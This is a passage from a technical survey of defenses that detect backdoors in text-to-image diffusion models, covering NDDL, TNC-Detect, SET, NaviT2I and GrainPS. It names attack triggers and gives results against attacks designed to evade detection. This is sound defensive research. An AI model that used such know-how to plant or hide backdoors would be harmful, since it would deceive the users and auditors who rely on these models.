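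DAA-S performed almost equally well with 10 to 200 denoising steps. Detection of Rickrolling improved with prompt length and was nearly perfect above 60 tokens, perhaps because the trigger overrides more words in longer prompts. The team also moved a Rickrolling text encoder into Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Realistic Vision, a heavily retrained variant. Without refitting, DAA-S still scored above 90% and DAA-I above 80%.

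Wang and colleagues also fitted the detectors on one attack at a time and tested them on all five. DAA-S averaged an AUROC of 90.3% when fitted on either Rickrolling or VillanDiffusion, which is higher than when it was fitted on all five together. When fitted on EvilEdit, IBA or BadT2I, it did worse than DAA-I, whose results varied little. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so fitting could affect these scores only through the choice of steps. The experiment is good evidence that the EOS signal occurs across attacks, but it does not test whether a threshold fitted on one attack works on another.

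The F1 scores in the table don't settle this either, because Wang and colleagues fitted the thresholds on triggered prompts from the same five attacks. For DAA-I, a defender without such prompts could try a threshold of zero, where the EOS token changes as fast as the average, but the paper doesn't report results for it.

### Learning how clean prompts behave

*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces NDDL, a defense that needs no triggered examples. NDDL trains a small network on clean prompts to predict each denoising step from the one before. It flags a prompt if the diffusion model's behavior departs too far from the prediction.

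Detecting backdoors from changes during denoising can only work if those changes are similar across clean prompts. Li and colleagues ran 1,000 clean prompts through Stable Diffusion 1.5 and measured how much the attention, the latent and the predicted noise changed between steps. The changes followed a similar curve whatever the prompt described. They also compared 500 prompts with copies containing triggers and found clear differences for every attack. The second finding is weaker evidence, since adding an ordinary word would also change how an image develops to some extent.

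NDDL summarizes each step with 12 kinds of measurement. The four for cross-attention, taken from the first such layer, are:

- entropy, which is high when attention is spread over many tokens and low when a few tokens dominate;
- effective rank, roughly the number of independent patterns in an attention map;
- the average attention each token receives;
- the disagreement among attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer.

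Effective rank connects NDDL with the assimilation that T2IShield measures. If all the tokens' maps had the same shape, the effective rank would be 1, even if some were stronger than others.

NDDL also takes four measurements each of the latent and the predicted noise. For both, it measures the signal's size, its change since the last step and how its energy divides between coarse and fine detail. The fourth measurement for the latent is how sharply its path bends from one step to the next, and for the noise it is the spread of values within each channel. NDDL puts all the measurements on a common scale, using only statistics from clean prompts, and combines them into a list of numbers r_t.

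The network G receives r_t and the step number t, and predicts how much the list will change. The prediction for the next step and its error are

r̂_{t+1} = r_t + G(r_t, t)

E_t = (1/d) ‖r_{t+1} − r̂_{t+1}‖²

where d is the length of the list. NDDL averages the errors over short windows, five steps long in the experiments, and takes the highest average as the prompt's score. Suppose the error is usually 1 but averages 4 in one window. Over all 50 steps, the average would be only 1.3, which is easy to miss, whereas the highest window scores 4.

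Li and colleagues set the threshold by fitting a normal distribution to the scores of a separate set of clean prompts and going m standard deviations above the mean. The defender's choice of m roughly determines the false alarm rate. The normal fit may underestimate that rate, because the highest of several averages tends to have a longer upper tail than a normal distribution.

### What the bound guarantees

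Li and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect large errors on triggered prompts. They assume that a clean prompt follows a rule F_t, so that r_{t+1} = F_t(r_t). A trigger adds a disturbance δ_t:

r^b_{t+1} = F_t(r^b_t) + δ_t

where r^b marks the triggered prompt. They also assume that the trained predictor is never further than η_t from the true rule. On a clean prompt, the prediction error R is then at most η_t. On a triggered prompt, the error consists of the disturbance plus the predictor's own mistake. The mistake can cancel at most η_t of the disturbance, so

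R ≥ ‖δ_t‖ − η_t

If η = 1, clean errors are at most 1. A disturbance of size 3 produces an error of at least 2, which is above the clean range. A disturbance of size 1.5 is only guaranteed to produce an error of at least 0.5, which could fall within the clean range. The bound therefore separates the two groups only if the disturbance is more than twice as large as η.

The result depends on demanding assumptions. The proof applies the limit η to triggered prompts, although the predictor was trained only on clean ones and may be far less accurate on triggered ones. This inaccuracy might help in practice, since a badly wrong prediction also raises the score, but the bound doesn't cover that effect. The rule F_t must also predict the next step from the summary alone. Because the U-Net uses the full latent and the prompt, two clean prompts can have the same summary at one step and different summaries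 at the next, and η must be large enough to allow for that.

The bound also assumes that a trigger causes a disturbance, which need not be true of attacks on the text encoder, such as Rickrolling. If a poisoned encoder produced exactly the vectors of an ordinary prompt for the target, the U-Net would generate the target image normally and δ would be zero. NDDL can detect encoder backdoors only because real ones produce unusual vectors.

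The paper also gives an upper bound on how far a triggered prompt can drift from its clean counterpart as disturbances accumulate. The bound allows the drift to grow but does not prove that it will.

### NDDL's results

Li and colleagues tested NDDL on BadT2I, EvilEdit, Rickrolling and two newer attacks, with 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts for each. The newer attacks are MasqLoRA, which hides the backdoor in a LoRA and uses the trigger "cool car", and STEBA, which inserts a backdoor faster and uses the trigger "A Object:". *STEDiff* (Pan, 2026) introduced both STEBA and the detector that came closest to NDDL in these tests. The table includes results for Stable Diffusion XL, a larger model that also has a U-Net.

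| Attack | Accuracy, SD 1.5 | AUROC, SD 1.5 | Accuracy, SD XL | AUROC, SD XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | 99.0% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| EvilEdit | 98.5% | 98.6% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| MasqLoRA | 98.2% | 98.3% | 98.1% | 98.2% |
| Rickrolling | 98.2% | 98.1% | 97.3% | 97.1% |
| STEBA | 96.8% | 97.0% | 97.2% | 97.0% |

The team also tested NDDL on two models that use a transformer in place of the U-Net. Its AUROC was 92.7% for Rickrolling on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 91.7% in a similar test on PixArt-α. These scores are lower, but they show that the approach does not require a U-Net.

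NDDL looks far better than DAA on BadT2I and EvilEdit, but the tests differ. Even T2IShield had an AUROC of 85.8% on EvilEdit in NDDL's test, compared with 57% to 64% in DAA's, so Li and colleagues may have used easier prompts or backdoors. AUROC and accuracy are also oddly close throughout. If clean and triggered scores followed normal distributions of equal width, an accuracy of 96.8% would correspond to an AUROC of about 99.6%, not the reported 97.0%. Either the scores have an unusual distribution or the team calculated AUROC from yes-or-no decisions.

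Accuracy also doesn't determine the false positive rate. A detector with 98% accuracy on a balanced test could have a false positive rate anywhere from 0% to 4%.

NDDL seems to work well because it combines signals. On BadT2I, its AUROC was 62.3% with attention alone, 59.5% with the latent alone and 62.9% with the noise alone. It rose to 88.8% with attention and the latent together, and to 99.2% with all three. No single signal was much better than guessing, which may help explain why DAA, which uses only attention, also did poorly on this attack.

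Steps 16 to 30, the middle of the process, were the most informative, and the first 15 steps were the least. Li and colleagues suggest that the trigger has little effect at the beginning, and that large natural changes hide its effect near the end. If a defender needs the middle steps, NDDL must run at least 30 of the 50 steps, compared with five or six for DAA.

### Replacing words to locate the trigger

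After NDDL flags a prompt, it searches for the trigger by replacing one token at a time with a word that carries little meaning, such as "a", "the", "some" or "of". If the score drops sharply, the replaced token was probably part of the trigger.

A replacement word can itself disturb the score. Li and colleagues therefore first try the candidates in clean prompts and keep only those that change the score very little. They then calculate, for each token i of the suspicious prompt p,

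C_i = S(p) − median of S(p with token i replaced)

where S is the NDDL score and the median is over the remaining candidates. Tokens with a C_i above a second threshold count as part of the trigger. Suppose a prompt scores 9. If replacing "latte" gives a median of 2, C is 7 and "latte" is a likely trigger. If replacing "man" gives 8.8, C is only 0.2.

Because it tests every token, this method can return a whole phrase, unlike T2IShield's halving search. If the trigger is "cool car", replacing either word should break it, and both words should stand out. The measure of success was strict, counting a prompt only if the method identified all of the trigger's tokens. It did so for the following shares of triggered prompts:

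| Trigger | SD 1.5 | SD XL |
|---|---|---|
| One token (BadT2I) | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| Several tokens (MasqLoRA) | 98.5% | 97.2% |
| Special character (Rickrolling) | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| Sentence (BadT2I) | 89.2% | 84.3% |

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 and PixArt-α, the share was about 87%.

The search takes a lot of computation. With nine replacement words, a 20-token prompt requires 180 more runs of the model. Li and colleagues also did not test IBA. Replacing a noun or verb with "the" would break the sentence structure that triggers IBA, so many harmless words could look like parts of the trigger.

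### Reading only the noise predictions

DAA and NDDL both need access to the model's internal signals, which a company may refuse to give an outside auditor. *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for this situation. The auditor receives a log of the U-Net's noise prediction at every step, which the model produces anyway, but never sees the weights or attention maps. The paper calls this gray-box access. The auditor also needs logs from 500 clean prompts.

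The detector, TNC-Detect, measures "temporal noise consistency", the mean squared difference between successive noise predictions for a prompt c:

TNC_t(c) = MSE(ε̂_t(c), ε̂_{t−1}(c))

With clean prompts, this value followed a fairly smooth curve. Triggers made it jump at certain steps, presumably because the backdoor pulled the image away from its normal course.

To decide how large a jump is suspicious, the auditor calculates the mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t at each step from the clean logs. A fixed limit such as μ_t + 3σ_t leads to false alarms because the detector checks many steps and flags a prompt if any step exceeds the limit. If the values were normally distributed and independent, 30 checks would flag about 4% of clean prompts, and 300 checks would flag about a third. A much higher limit would avoid this but miss real triggers in the early steps, where the noise varies most.

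Wang and colleagues instead use a limit that varies by step, μ_t + k_t σ_t. The multiplier k_t is 2.5 at the step with the largest standard deviation σ_t, 6 at the step with the smallest, and between those values at other steps. If σ_t ranged from 5 down to 1, the margin above the mean would be 12.5 at the most variable step and 6 at the least variable. The detector checks the first 30 of 50 denoising steps.

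The test used Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 500 clean and 500 triggered prompts per attack. The last row covers a backdoor made with DreamBooth, which teaches a model a new subject from a few pictures.

| Attack | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | 96.2% | 100% |
| BadT2I, one-token trigger | 93.8% | 96.7% |
| BadT2I, sentence trigger | 91.2% | 95.8% |
| EvilEdit | 74.4% | 80.4% |
| DreamBooth backdoor | 74.9% | 81.3% |
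| Average | 86.1% | 90.8% |

The BadT2I backdoors in TNC-Detect's test pasted a fixed patch into the image, whereas those in DAA's test swapped objects. This difference could explain much of the gap between 97% and 61%. On EvilEdit, which swapped objects in both tests, TNC-Detect and DAA-S have almost the same AUROC.

Even that score may overstate how well TNC-Detect works. All the triggered EvilEdit prompts contained "beautiful dog", while none of the clean ones mentioned a dog, so the detector may have responded partly to the subject of the picture. The test also does not show how often it would flag a clean prompt about a dog. DAA was tested more strictly, because its clean prompts were the triggered ones with the trigger removed.

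On other models, the average AUROC was 85.6% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 82.5% for Stable Diffusion XL, where it was only 65.3% for EvilEdit backdoors. Stable Diffusion 3 does not predict noise in the same way, so the method compared successive latents instead and averaged 87.6% on the two BadT2I backdoors.

The detector also depends on the guidance scale, which affects the size of the noise predictions. When Wang and colleagues used a clean baseline measured at a scale of 7.5 but generated images at other scales, detection became much worse. It recovered when the baseline used the same scale as the images. A service that lets users choose the scale would therefore need several baselines.

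An attacker who knows about the detector could train the backdoor to keep successive noise predictions close together. When Wang and colleagues tried this, detection got worse, but so did the images, even for clean prompts. They also trained BadT2I backdoors to act only in the late steps that the detector ignores, and these never produced the target. They attribute this failure to the late steps only refining details. A backdoor whose target is a fine texture might still work in those steps.

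For BadT2I, the anomalies appeared mainly in the first fifth of denoising, whereas NDDL detected the same attack worst in the early steps. Both results can be right, because the two methods measure different things and the BadT2I backdoors they were tested on may have had different targets. Given these results, watching only one part of the process is risky when the attack is unknown.

Knowing where the anomalies occur also helps remove the backdoor. Starting from one flagged prompt, a language model writes 100 longer versions that keep the original wording, so they contain the trigger even though nobody knows what it is. A separate model without the backdoor generates a normal image for each. The provider then retrains the compromised model on these images, only at the denoising steps with anomalies. In tests on four backdoors, this cut the average attack success rate from 84.9% to 1.5%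 in about three minutes on an A100 graphics card, with little change in image quality for clean prompts. The provider needs a second model that doesn't react to the same trigger, which could be hard to confirm if both models use a text encoder from the same source.

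## Rescaling attention to expose a trigger

DAA, NDDL and TNC-Detect all record what a model does during a normal run. An attacker can train a backdoor to leave few traces in such a run, as IBA does with its attention maps. SET, which Li and colleagues introduced in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* in April 2026, instead disturbs the model by multiplying its attention scores by a series of factors, then measures how much the output of the cross-attention layers changes. The output tends to change differently for clean and triggered prompts, an effect the paper calls cross-attention scaling response divergence.

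The idea comes from defenses for image classifiers. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) multiplied every pixel of an image by factors such as 3, 5 and 7 and checked how often the classifier still gave the same label. Triggered images mostly kept their label, while clean ones tended to lose it. *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplied some of the classifier's parameters by 1.5, with a similar result.

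Both teams repeated the experiment on a classifier without a backdoor. Confidence fell for both clean and triggered images, which is good evidence that the backdoor caused the difference. Li and colleagues report no such control for SET. A trigger's odd character or unusual word order might affect the attention output even in a clean model.

### What a scaling factor does

SET multiplies a cross-attention layer's score matrix, S = QKᵀ/√d, by a factor λ before the softmax:

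R^λ = softmax(λS)V

Setting λ = 1 gives the normal output. Raising λ above 1 widens the gaps between scores, so the highest-scoring token gets more of the attention, while lowering it below 1 spreads attention more evenly.

The paper works through a case with one image position and two tokens. The tokens have scores a and b, attention weights p1 and p2, and values v1 and v2, which are single numbers here. The output is p1·v1 + p2·v2, and its sensitivity, the rate at which it changes with λ at λ = 1, is

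p1·p2·(a − b)·(v1 − v2)

Suppose a clean prompt has two tokens, with scores of 1 and 0 and values of 1 and 0. The weights are 0.731 and 0.269, so the sensitivity is 0.731 × 0.269 × 1 × 1 ≈ 0.20. If a trigger raises the first score to 4, the weights become 0.982 and 0.018, and the sensitivity falls to 0.982 × 0.018 × 4 × 1 ≈ 0.07. The first token already has nearly all the attention, so a slight rescaling changes little. But if the trigger also has an unusual value, say 5 instead of 1, the sensitivity rises to about 0.35. A trigger can therefore make the output less or more sensitive to rescaling than a clean prompt does.

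### What the theorem proves

SET measures movement as the mean squared error between R^λ and the normal output. Li and colleagues prove that when λ is close to 1, the average movement for a group of prompts is approximately

D(λ) ≈ Γ(λ − 1)²

where Γ is the group's average squared sensitivity at a given layer and denoising step. In the example, Γ is about 0.039 for the clean prompt and 0.005 for the triggered prompt with the ordinary value. If clean and triggered prompts have different values of Γ, their average curves separate as soon as λ moves slightly away from 1. The proof is a Taylor expansion, with conditions that keep the derivatives from growing too large.

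The theorem assumes that the two values of Γ differ and does not derive this from any property of backdoors, so it would apply equally well to clean prompts about cats and clean prompts about cars. It also concerns only averages, and two groups with different averages can still overlap heavily. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether triggered prompts stand out. The paper plots the movement for Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion, BadT2I and IBA. The clean and triggered curves are separate in all four, although which curve is higher can depend on the attack.

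SET also uses factors of 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20, which are far from the values near 1 that the theorem covers. The table shows how far the output moves in the two-token example, where both columns use values of 1 and 0.

| λ | Clean prompt (scores 1 and 0) | Triggered prompt (scores 4 and 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.019 | 0.006 |
| 0.2 | 0.181 | 0.292 |
| 10 | 0.269 | 0.018 |

The clean prompt moves more at λ = 1.1, but the triggered one moves more at λ = 0.2, because weakening the scores returns attention to a token that had almost none. Extrapolating linearly from the clean prompt's sensitivity at λ = 1 predicts a movement of 1.77 at λ = 10, but the largest possible movement in that direction is 0.27. The sensitivities at λ = 1 are therefore a poor guide to movement at the factors SET uses. Li and colleagues acknowledge at the end of their proof that the factors are a practical choice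 and that using them is not evidence that the approximation holds so far from 1.

Scaling changes how much each token's value vector contributes to the output. If the image features stay the same, a token with weight p_j gets the new weight p_j^λ / Σ_k p_k^λ, which depends only on the original weights, so scaling reveals nothing new about them. At λ = 0.2, weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become about 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20, so a token that had 1% of the attention now has 20%. This might be how SET detects IBA prompts, whose attention maps look ordinary at λ = 1, but the paper doesn't test that explanation.

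### From movements to a decision

SET runs the first five denoising steps normally and records the output of selected cross-attention layers. These layers work at 16 by 16 resolution in the U-Net's "down" and "up" blocks, which shrink the image features and enlarge them again. SET then repeats the five steps once with each of five scaling factors and calculates the movement at every layer and step. This gives 25 numbers per layer, which SET joins into one feature vector. The six runs total 30 denoising steps, compared with 50 for a typical image, though the paper gives no timings.

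During the scaled runs, SET also multiplies the scores in the self-attention layers, where image positions exchange information. This spreads the disturbance further through the image features, which changes S in later layers. The theorem does not cover this either, because it assumes S is fixed.

The remaining task is to learn what the vectors of clean prompts look like, for which SET uses 1,000 examples. It puts the numbers on a common scale, and a small neural network, the encoder, compresses each vector into a shorter one, z. SET averages the clean prompts' z vectors, discards the few that lie farthest from the average, and takes the average of the rest as a fixed center c. It then trains the encoder and a radius R to minimize

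R² + (1/(νN)) Σ_i max(0, ‖z_i − c‖² − R²)

where N is the number of clean prompts. This approach comes from Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, which introduced a method called Deep SVDD. The first term favors a small sphere around the center, and the second penalizes clean prompts that fall outside it.

The setting ν controls the balance. With N = 1,000 and ν = 0.05, νN is 50, so a slightly larger sphere lowers the total only if more than 50 clean prompts are outside, and about 5% of the training prompts end up there. The share could be higher for new clean prompts, since the encoder has not trained on them. SET flags a prompt if its squared distance from c exceeds R².

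### SET's scores

Li and colleagues tested SET on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, as prompts.

| Attack | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 99.6% | 97.9% |
| VillanDiffusion | 99.6% | 96.9% |
| BadT2I | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| EvilEdit | 83.4% | 65.1% |
| IBA | 92.9% | 64.9% |
| Average | 95.1% | 84.8% |

The average AUROC is about nine points higher than that of the best competing method in the same test. The most notable result is for IBA, the stealthiest of the five attacks.

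SET's learned boundary reached only 64.9% accuracy on IBA, when guessing would give 50%. If the scores of clean and triggered prompts followed normal distributions of equal width, an AUROC of 92.9% would allow an accuracy of about 85% with the best threshold. In an evenly split test, 64.9% accuracy means that the true positive rate was only about 30 points higher than the false positive rate. If SET wrongly flagged 5% of clean prompts, it would have caught about 35% of the IBA prompts. The paper reports neither rate. Like DAA, SET ranks IBA prompts well but puts the threshold in the wrong place, even though it learns the threshold from the model under inspection.

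The EvilEdit score, like TNC-Detect's, may be too high because all the triggered prompts contained "beautiful cat" and the clean ones were random captions. A boundary learned from short photo captions also might not work for the longer and stranger prompts people type into image generators.

The experiments do not test SET against an attack designed to evade it. Guo and colleagues ran such a test on SCALE-UP by training a backdoored classifier to give scaled-up triggered images their correct labels. SCALE-UP's AUROC fell to 46.7%, but the backdoor became unreliable when the images contained a little random noise.

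### How fragile the settings are

In an ablation study, Li and colleagues changed one setting at a time and measured average performance across the attacks. The results for the number of clean training prompts are hard to explain.

| Clean prompts | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 37.8% | 54.9% |
| 800 | 61.8% | 63.7% |
| 1,000 (default) | 95.1% | 84.8% |
| 1,200 | 44.5% | 62.1% |
| 1,500 | 70.1% | 74.7% |

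The paper suggests that too few prompts describe normal behavior poorly, while too many add variety and so enlarge the clean region. This could explain a single peak, but not a fall to 44.5% followed by a rise to 70.1%. A larger radius would also only move the threshold, which does not affect the AUROC. The encoder's training may be unstable, so that a somewhat different set of prompts produces a very different encoder. The paper reports one score per setting and no variation between runs, so a defender cannot tell whether a different set of 1,000 clean prompts would also reach 95%.

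The other settings matter just as much:

| Change from the default | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Only factors above 1 | 77.6% |
| Only factors below 1 | 34.3% |
| All layers | 64.7% |
| Only the down, up or middle layers | 53.9% to 57.9% |
| No self-attention scaling | 33.8% |
| Scaling after the softmax | 45.7% |
| Attention weights only, without V | 37.5% to 42.6% |
| Other choices of denoising step | 14.3% to 68.3% |

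Some of these drops make sense. Multiplying by λ after the softmax makes the layer's output λ times as large, so the movement reflects the output's size, not how the softmax divides attention among the tokens. Combining factors above and below 1 also helps in the two-token example, where the two prompts change places.

The drop without self-attention scaling is more troubling. That version follows the theorem more closely than the default does, yet it does worse than chance, so the theory explains little of SET's success.

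Ten of the 18 alternatives in the study have an AUROC below 50%. The lowest is 14.3%, which would become 85.7% if the ranking were reversed. The ranking is therefore still informative, but a defender without triggered prompts would not know to reverse it.

NDDL seems less sensitive, at least to the choice of sampling method (the rule for removing noise at each step). Li and colleagues, a different team from SET's, tried four methods, and NDDL's AUROC on BadT2I stayed between 97.0% and 99.2%. They did not vary the number of clean prompts or include SET in their comparison. A defender also can't copy settings from one detector to the other, because SET's five steps fall in the stage where NDDL did worst.

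### Choosing settings without an attack

SET needs no triggered prompts for training, but its developers used them to justify its settings. They defend each default by its scores in the ablation study, which are the averages from the main test. The 95.1% is therefore the score of the best of 19 configurations, measured on the same attacks used to compare them.

Lu and Yan (2026), in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, measured the effect of a similar practice on detectors that learn from normal graphs, such as diagrams of molecules. Choosing which saved version of a detector to use by its score on the labeled test set raised the average AUROC by 5.12 points, compared with using the final version. They linked about half of this gain to choosing the version and reporting its score on the same graphs. These figures may not carry over to image models, but the choice of setting matters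 more for SET, since even its best alternative setting scored 17.5 points below the default.

Such sensitivity is common in detectors based on neural networks. *MacrOData* (2026), a benchmark for finding outliers in tabular data, reports that the performance of these detectors varied substantially across only five random configurations of each.

Training loss is not a reliable way to choose the settings, because a low loss does not imply good detection. An encoder that mapped every prompt to the center would bring SET's loss to zero and detect nothing. *Fast Unsupervised Deep Outlier Model Selection with Hypernetworks* (2023) makes the same point about outlier detectors in general. Other criteria that need no labels may not help much either. Lu and Yan cite an evaluation in which such criteria, used alone, did not do significantly better than choosing at random.

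A defender can make some choices using clean data. Hou and colleagues choose how many layers to scale by checking how scaling affects a classifier's performance on clean images. A SET user could measure the false positive rate on clean prompts held out of training, or train several encoders on different clean prompts and check whether they rank new prompts in the same order. This comparison could reveal an unstable detector, but it would not prove that a stable one detects backdoors.

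A simpler detector might avoid part of the problem. In *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, Röchner, Kammler and colleagues (2025) tested a rule that counts how many of an item's measurements fall in the top or bottom 5% of the normal range. On a standard benchmark, it ranked slightly ahead of Deep SVDD, the method behind SET's boundary, although the difference was not statistically significant. Applying this rule directly to SET's feature vectors would show whether the instability comes from the encoder or from the attention signal.

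The most useful missing experiment is to choose SET's settings using four attacks and test them on the fifth, because a defender facing an unknown backdoor could not have used it to choose the settings.

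## Changing the prompt and watching the response

SET disturbs the attention scores, but a defender can instead change the prompt and compare the model's behavior before and after. If one word has more influence than its meaning can explain, or if the image barely changes when the prompt does, the prompt may contain a trigger. NaviT2I and GrainPS look for such effects inside the model, while UFID and BlackMirror use only the generated images. Textual perturbation and PEPPER skip detection and rewrite every prompt to try to break any trigger it contains.

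### Masking one word at a time

NaviT2I, from Zhai and colleagues, replaces one token at a time with a padding token and measures how much the U-Net's neuron activity changes. It skips very common words such as "a" and "on", which would make poor triggers because they appear in many ordinary prompts.

NaviT2I grew out of an experiment on four backdoored models. In prompts with a Rickrolling or VillanDiffusion trigger, masking an ordinary word changed almost nothing, because the trigger controlled the whole image. In BadT2I and EvilEdit prompts, the ordinary words kept their influence, but masking the trigger still had a larger effect than masking another word, though by a smaller margin. NaviT2I therefore only needs the trigger to have a noticeably larger effect than the other words, even if those words still influence the image.

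Let c be the original prompt and c_k the same prompt with token k masked. For most layers, NaviT2I computes

δ_l(c, c_k) = (1/n_l) ‖A_l(c) − A_l(c_k)‖₁

where A_l is the layer's output and n_l is the number of values in it. This is the average absolute change. For convolutional layers, which process the image as a grid, NaviT2I first averages each channel over the grid. Adding up the results for all layers gives δ(c, c_k). Every run starts from the same noise, so any difference comes from the masked token.

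Important ordinary words also cause large changes. Removing "dog" from a prompt about a dog alters the whole picture. NaviT2I corrects for this by dividing by the change in the text encoder's output T:

V_k = δ(c, c_k) / ‖T(c) − T(c_k)‖₂

Suppose masking "dog" changes the activations by 6 and the text vectors by 6, while masking an invisible trigger character changes the activations by 5 and the text vectors by 1. "Dog" looks more suspicious without the correction, which gives "dog" a value of 1 and the trigger a value of 5. The correction should help least with Rickrolling, because its poisoned encoder also changes the text vectors a lot when the trigger is masked, yet NaviT2I detected that attack almost perfectly.

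The prompt's score is its largest V_k divided by the average of the values below the 75th percentile. If six tokens have values of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 5.0, the four below the 75th percentile average 0.95 and the score is 5.3. If the last value were 1.3, the score would be 1.4.

Like NDDL, NaviT2I sets its threshold by fitting a normal distribution to the scores of clean prompts. Its limit is low, at 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and would flag about 11.5% of clean prompts if their scores were normally distributed. A limit of two standard deviations would flag about 2.3% but miss more triggers.

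### Why NaviT2I stops after one step

NaviT2I runs only the first denoising step. Zhai and colleagues support this choice with a theorem about how far a well-trained model's noise predictions can differ between two prompts. The difference is at most proportional to

(1/α) exp(−1/(2σ_t²))

where σ_t is the noise level at step t. The number α is greater than zero if no image makes a prompt either certain or impossible. At σ_t = 1 the exponential is 0.61, but at σ_t = 0.2 it is less than 0.000004, so the prompt can hardly affect the prediction once most of the noise is gone.

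The theorem gives only an upper limit, so it rules out large effects late in the process but does not prove that early ones are large, and triggers do not appear in it. An experiment gives more direct support. The team switched between a clean prompt and a triggered one partway through a 50-step run, and the final image followed whichever prompt came first, even when that prompt had fewer steps.

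NDDL's poor results in the early steps do not contradict this, because NDDL has to predict how an image will develop from unfamiliar noise, while NaviT2I compares runs with the same noise.

### How well masking works

Zhai and colleagues tested NaviT2I on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with captions from MS-COCO. The personalization backdoor in the table is the same type as the Textual Inversion attack described earlier.

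| Backdoor | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, whole prompt replaced | 99.9% | 91.2% |
| Rickrolling, style changed | 99.8% | 91.8% |
| VillanDiffusion, one-token trigger | 98.9% | 94.5% |
| VillanDiffusion, two-token trigger | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| Personalization | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| BadT2I patch, one-token trigger | 97.0% | 91.4% |
| BadT2I patch, sentence trigger | 89.7% | 79.2% |
| EvilEdit | 85.5% | 71.7% |
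| Average | 96.3% | 89.3% |

The EvilEdit score is more convincing than the similar scores for SET and TNC-Detect. All the prompts in this test, including the clean ones, mentioned a cat, so NaviT2I could not score well just by recognizing the subject. The accuracy of 71.7% is still poor for a defender who has to rely on the threshold.

A two-token trigger causes little trouble because the backdoor usually needs both tokens, so masking either one disables it. The sentence trigger, "I like this photo.", is harder to detect. One likely reason is that several suspicious tokens can raise the average used in the score. If the six values above were 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 4.8, 4.9 and 5.0, one of the high values would remain in the average, and the score would fall from 5.3 to 2.7.

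That is a reason to doubt how well NaviT2I would handle IBA, where the trigger is spread over the structure of the whole sentence. Zhai and colleagues tested a stylistic trigger but not a syntactic one. They trained BadT2I to respond to prompts written in the style of the Bible, but the backdoor worked only 28.5% of the time and was also activated by 16.3% of clean prompts. They suspected that the U-Net could not easily learn such triggers. IBA avoids this difficulty by altering the text encoder. Li and colleagues, who developed SET, report that existing input-level defenses are much weaker against such implicit triggers.

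NaviT2I also works on the transformer-based Stable Diffusion 3.5. Its AUROC there was 99.9% for Rickrolling backdoors that replaced the prompt and 82.8% for those that changed the style.

The amount of computation grows with the number of content words, K, because the model must process the original prompt and K masked copies for one step each. The MS-COCO captions had about six content words, so NaviT2I needed seven steps, compared with 50 to generate an image. It took 1.24 seconds per prompt on an RTX 3090, compared with 7.4 seconds for T2IShield. A prompt with 40 content words would need 41 steps, and one that filled all 77 positions would need about as many steps as generating one and a half images. People who write long lists of descriptive terms would lose most of the speed advantage.

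### When a modifier changes what a noun means

GrainPS splits the prompt into parts instead of removing words from it. In *Fine-grained Prompt Screening*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) noticed that a trigger distorts the information the U-Net receives about particular objects. In a clean model, "cat" and "beautiful cat" produce similar key and value vectors in the cross-attention layers. In a model where EvilEdit has linked "beautiful cat" to a zebra, the two phrases produce very different vectors, even though adding "beautiful" barely changes the meaning.

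The procedure is as follows:

1. A language tool tags each word's part of speech and picks out the object words, such as "cat" and "table".
2. GrainPS pairs every word in the prompt with every object word. A prompt with 12 words and three objects gives 36 pairs.
3. It passes each pair and the object word alone through the text encoder and the cross-attention projections, then averages the cosine similarity of the results over all the layers.
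4. It subtracts the similarity that BERT, a separate language model, assigns to the same two phrases.

The last step allows for words that change an object. A "motorcycle store" is quite different from a "store", so a low similarity in the image model is normal. If the image model gives this pair a similarity of 0.45 and BERT gives 0.65, the final score is −0.20. If "beautiful cat" and "cat" have similarities of 0.40 and 0.90, the score is −0.50, which indicates that adding "beautiful" changes the image more than its ordinary meaning would explain.

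GrainPS marks a pair as suspicious if its score is below −0.29, the average of the lowest 5% of scores from 1,000 clean prompts. It then counts the suspicious pairs for each word, giving double weight to pairs of neighboring words, and flags the prompt if any word's total is too high. The −0.29 cutoff stays between −0.291 and −0.275 with anything from 10 to 10,000 clean prompts, whereas SET's performance collapsed when the number of clean prompts changed.

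This approach suits a backdoor that replaces one object and leaves the background alone. GrainPS checks each object separately rather than testing whether the trigger controls the whole image, so it can detect that a cat has been replaced even when the sofa or beach behind it is unchanged. A trigger that takes over the entire prompt disturbs many objects at once and is even easier to detect.

Xu and colleagues trained six backdoors for each of four attacks and tested each with 300 clean and 300 triggered prompts. The last column is calculated from the average precision and recall.

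| Attack | Precision | Recall | F1 | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 99.1% | 94.5% | 96.7% | about 1% |
| VillanDiffusion | 94.2% | 92.0% | 93.1% | about 6% |
| Personalization | 91.0% | 86.9% | 88.4% | about 9% |
| EvilEdit | 84.0% | 90.6% | 86.9% | about 17% |

In the same test, T2IShield had an F1 of 36% on EvilEdit, and UFID had 6%. False alarms are still a problem, since GrainPS flagged roughly one in six clean prompts on the EvilEdit models.

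GrainPS flags a particular word as suspicious, so it also locates the trigger without a separate search. On EvilEdit, its F1 for locating triggers was 83.6%, while T2IShield's halving search scored zero. GrainPS's scoring needs no denoising in principle, but it reportedly took 11.8 seconds per prompt, far longer than NaviT2I.

Xu and colleagues did not test BadT2I or IBA. IBA looks especially difficult for GrainPS, because a pair of words taken out of its sentence no longer contains the trigger.

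### Images that stay too similar

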